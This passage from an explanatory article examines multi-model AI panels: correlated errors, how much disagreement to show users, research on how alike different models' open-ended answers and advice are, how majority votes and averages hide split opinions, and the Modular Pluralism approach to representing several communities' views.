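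Sasahara and colleagues also simulated correlated panels of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate. When the hidden scores that determined whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.5, the share of questions with visible dissent fell from 95% to 63%. All 14 were wrong together on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million for independent advisers, and a user could not distinguish those votes from unanimous correct ones.

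#### What to show the user

Designers of a product that queries several models have to decide how much of the models' disagreement to show. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing three designs. The first shows every verdict, the second adds the margin and an estimate of confidence, and the third gives a single reconciled answer with the full panel available on request. All three would explain how much disagreement is normal.

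Sasahara and colleagues have not tested these designs on people. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba in which one dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to go along with the rest, while wider disagreement confused them. That result favors a reconciled answer when the vote is badly split. But with a medical scan, for example, only a minority of the advisers might raise the possibility of cancer. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping such a warning visible even if the system presents the majority's answer.

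## Opinions, advice and values: questions with no single right answer

The law exam came with an answer key. No key exists for what to study, how to describe time, or whether a city should close its center to cars. Accuracy cannot show whether several models answer such questions better than one, so an ensemble needs another standard:

- Coverage is the share of reasonable views that an answer mentions.
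- Match is how closely the answers, over many runs, follow the shares of a population that hold each view.
- Balance is whether each view gets a fair amount of space.

These standards can conflict. Suppose 80% of people hold view A, 15% hold B and 5% hold C. An answer that describes all three has full coverage. A system that matches the population by giving each user one view would give C to only 5% of users. A balanced answer might give the three views equal space, which would make C look much more popular than it is. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable and whose opinions count.

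### How similar open-ended answers are

A panel can cover several views only if its members offer different ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them for the main test. One was for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. In the full collection, 58% of requests involved creative writing and 15% brainstorming, so the results apply more to writing and ideas than to politics. The researchers ran more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

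They compared answers using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto.

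Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may add little real diversity if its members share training, but they leave open why models give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgments, attributes the similarity to the models' similar design and training, which may also explain why they make the same factual errors.

### What similarity to expect

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that randomly paired answers are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They measured the similarity of pairs of answers from 43 of the original models that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they separated the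 ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. The 61% figure comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is weak evidence of agreement between different companies' models.

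Counting ideas avoids some of these problems. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors each about time, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the share was 85.1%. For the 43 original models it was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so a typical topic would give lower figures. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that the answers form two main groups, rivers and weavers, but their count confirms that most models choose the same metaphor.

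People might also choose a river, since the metaphor goes back to ancient Greece, but neither study measured how often they do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests: finding unusual uses for objects such as a fork, listing ten unrelated words, and writing a chain of associations from a starting word. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the comparison included only one model from each of seven developers. Yet each model's answers, judged separately, were at least as original as a typical person's, so a user who sees one answer can't tell how many other users have received something similar. The models date from 2024, and lists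 of words are simpler than opinions, but the human baseline makes this better evidence that models' answers are unusually alike than a similarity score alone.

### The same advice for everyone

Models also tend to agree on everyday advice. Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and recorded 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that 73% of the answers to a question about a life-changing book named *Man's Search for Meaning*. When the question was what to study, 90% named computer science. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund. An independent recount of Collier's data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

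A majority vote would make such advice even more uniform. If 73% of the answers in a pool name the same book, a majority of five answers drawn at random will name it 87% of the time.

Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer helped little, because they then mostly gave the same second choice. Schaeffer and colleagues had somewhat better results with metaphors. When the prompt described a poet known for startling imagery, or asked for something most models would not write, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify. But the share Claude couldn't classify rose from 20% to at least 39%, and the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Collier found that specific details about the user's situation changed the advice, as did giving the model a random number to choose with. Collier tested models with no system prompt or memory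 of earlier conversations, so people whose chatbot already has information about them may get more varied advice.

Uniform advice can still be good. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied American investors whose investment platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Using the assistant shifted their investments from individual stocks toward index funds by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the investors with the least diversified portfolios. Giving each investor a different recommendation just for variety might have left them worse off.

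A name becomes less useful as more projects adopt it, whereas an index fund does not become a worse investment because a neighbor got the same advice. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave 19 models ten naming tasks in 505 runs, and nine models agreed on names like Ledgerly. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the number of projects called Ledgerly rose from 10 to 803, though not all of those names necessarily came from AI.

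### Where models still differ

The models in *Artificial Hivemind* were similar but not interchangeable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written at least one of them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if every model wrote only its own distinctive kind of answer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

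Differences are easier to see when a question asks for a ranking. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a few hundred "top three" questions that a website put to 12 models from different companies. Each model's list earned full credit for an item that the other 11 collectively ranked in the same position, and half credit for an item they ranked in a different position. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the others.

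| Models | Agreement with the other eleven |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the highest | 0.59 |
| Average of five Chinese models | 0.47 |
| Average of six American models | 0.38 |
| Mistral, the only European model | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku, the lowest | 0.32 |

The Chinese average falls to 0.44 without DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen scored the same as the American average, so this is weak evidence of a national difference. The score also measures agreement with this particular panel, not a cultural outlook. All the prompts were in English, so the results don't show whether a model's opinions change from one language to another.

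Rival models agree closely on some political questions. PsyPost describes a test in which five AI systems, including xAI's Grok, were given ten polarizing statements and had to argue that each was true, argue that it was false, or decline to take a position. All five reached the same conclusion on nine of them, despite Grok's "anti-woke" branding. However, the prompt told each system to be an "evidence-focused assistant" and rely on public evidence, which probably made their answers more alike. If evidence can settle a statement, it is a question of fact even when people divide over it politically. Agreement on such statements doesn't show that the systems would agree on a question of values, such as how much privacy to give up for security.

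Models can have the same most common answer but differ in how often they give it. Suppose one model supports closing a city center to cars in 95% of its samples and another in 60%. Comparing their most common answers shows perfect agreement, but comparing their probabilities shows a gap of 35 points. Taking a vote over many samples from each model hides that gap. Agreement also depends on the level of detail. Two models that both recommend a trip to Rome may disagree about the three best things to do there.

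### What a vote or an average does to a split opinion

If six members of a panel want to ban all cars from the city center and four want no restrictions, what the user learns depends on how the program combines their answers.

| Method | What the user sees | Original views shown |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Ban all cars | 1 of 2 |
| Merged compromise | Ban cars on some days | 0 of 2 |
| One member chosen at random | A ban for 60% of users, no restrictions for 40% | 1 of 2 |
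| Both views with their counts | Six for a ban, four for no restrictions | 2 of 2 |

The vote doesn't show the user that 40% of the panel disagreed. No member proposed the compromise, though it may sound balanced. Averaging numerical answers can also produce a position that no member held. If 0 means no restrictions and 10 means a complete ban, the panel's average is 6, although every member chose either 0 or 10.

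The larger the panel, the more often its majority vote matches the more common answer. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of favoring the ban, a majority vote of 11 answers favors it 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 does so about 98% of the time. On factual questions that models usually get right, this is the gain in accuracy that Condorcet's theorem predicts, but on questions of opinion it turns a modest majority among individual answers into near unanimity among panel votes.

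A compromise can still be useful when a group has to make one decision. Both sides might accept a ban that applies only on some days, even though neither prefers it. But the merged answer would have to present this as a possible compromise, not as the panel's opinion.

Using a judge model to select the best answer is also difficult when people disagree about which is best. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Models' scores matched the average human ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. A judge's choice may therefore reflect its own preference rather than a difference in quality.

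### Keeping views apart

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) tests a system that uses several models to represent different views. Its researchers made six "community models" by further training copies of Mistral-7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning texts from news and social media. A larger main model, such as ChatGPT, then uses their comments in one of three ways, which follow a distinction by Sorensen and colleagues:

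- To show a range of views, all six community models comment on the question and the main model summarizes their comments. The researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- To steer toward one view, the user names a value or a group. The main model picks the comment that best reflects it and bases its answer on that comment.
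- To match a distribution, the main model reads each comment separately and gives a probability for every possible answer. The program then averages these probabilities, with a weight for each community.

For k communities, the last method calculates

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where d₁ is the set of probabilities after reading the first community's comment, w₁ is that community's share of the population, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose three communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of a population, and their comments lead to probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10% for "yes". The result is 0.27 + 0.24 + 0.03, or 54% "yes" and 46% "no". A vote among the communities would return only "yes". Averaging works here because it combines the shares of people who hold each view and leaves the views themselves unchanged. But a user who gets a single answer drawn from this distribution still sees only one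 side.

#### What the experiments found

The researchers compared Modular Pluralism with the main model alone, the main model instructed to reflect diverse values, and a version that chose one community model for each question. They gave each system situations with lists of relevant values and measured how many of those values its answers reflected. With one main model, Modular Pluralism covered 28% more than the best baseline, and with another it covered 50% more. Human judges also found its answers more pluralistic than all three baselines' answers. The instruction to reflect diverse values often just produced answers in an "on one hand", "on the other" template.

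Two further tests measured steering. In the first, the system had to decide whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. In the second, it had to predict the most common survey answer among a group of Americans defined by party, religion, income or another trait.

| Test and main model | Alone | Told to reflect diverse values | One community model chosen first | Modular Pluralism |
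|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values, Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 27.9% | 35.0% | 52.2% |
| Values, ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Surveys, Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 45.6% | 40.3% | 50.8% |
| Surveys, ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |

Accuracy is meaningful in these tests because the questions are about what follows from a particular value or what a particular group thinks, not which view is right. Llama 2's 31-point gain on the first test is partly due to a poor baseline, since random guessing among three answers would score about 33%. ChatGPT's gains of 13 and 3 points are more informative. Choosing a community model before seeing any comments made ChatGPT worse than it was alone, but choosing among all six comments helped. Routers have a similar disadvantage on factual questions.

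The researchers tested the third method on moral dilemmas and international opinion surveys. On the dilemmas, the system's probabilities were on average 16% closer to the target than those of the best baseline. For ambiguous dilemmas, the target was an even split between two actions, which the researchers assumed rather than measured from people's answers. The surveys are a better test because they record real answers from each country. Across the dilemmas and surveys, the reported improvement was at least 10.9%.

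None of the three baselines gave the main model six comments from a single model playing six roles, so some of the gain may come from reading more comments rather than from training separate models. A role may be more useful for expressing a point of view than for recalling a fact. The models are also old, and a current model might need less help to describe several sides of an argument.

### Whom a panel represents

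A panel of commercial models may represent their developers better than it represents the public. Feng and colleagues point out that the teams behind leading models are very alike: they work for large technology companies, many of their members have advanced degrees, and some demographic groups are overrepresented. They use this to argue against relying on a single model, but it also applies to a panel of such models. They also cite evidence that language models often have a Western cultural outlook. If every model on the panel shares that outlook, adding another like them will not correct it.

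The choice of members also determines how much influence each country has. The website that Magic Numbers describes used six American models, five Chinese ones and one from Europe, with at most one from each company. Its creator calls this mix arbitrary and suggests models from India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as possible additions. Eleven of the 12 models recommended a green, cream or greige bedroom and one recommended terracotta. Because this split depends on which models were chosen, it doesn't measure what share of people would like each color.

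Feng and colleagues reply that communities should help build the systems that represent them. In Modular Pluralism, a group that the system leaves out could train a small model on its own texts and add it to the pool, without retraining the main model. This matters because, as Feng and colleagues note, companies have little financial reason to serve such groups.

The reply is reasonable, but someone still has to choose the communities and their weights. *Modular Pluralism* suggests using the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. Those shares leave out unregistered people and don't represent differences in age or religion within a party. Texts from a political community may also overrepresent its journalists and its most active social media users. In the survey test, the system improved most on questions about political parties, by 12.8% compared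 with an average of 8.9% across all traits. The researchers had chosen the community models' training texts for their political lean, so this suggests a system mainly gets better at representing the differences its designers thought to include. Surveys can reveal the groups it still represents badly, but only on questions that pollsters have asked those groups.
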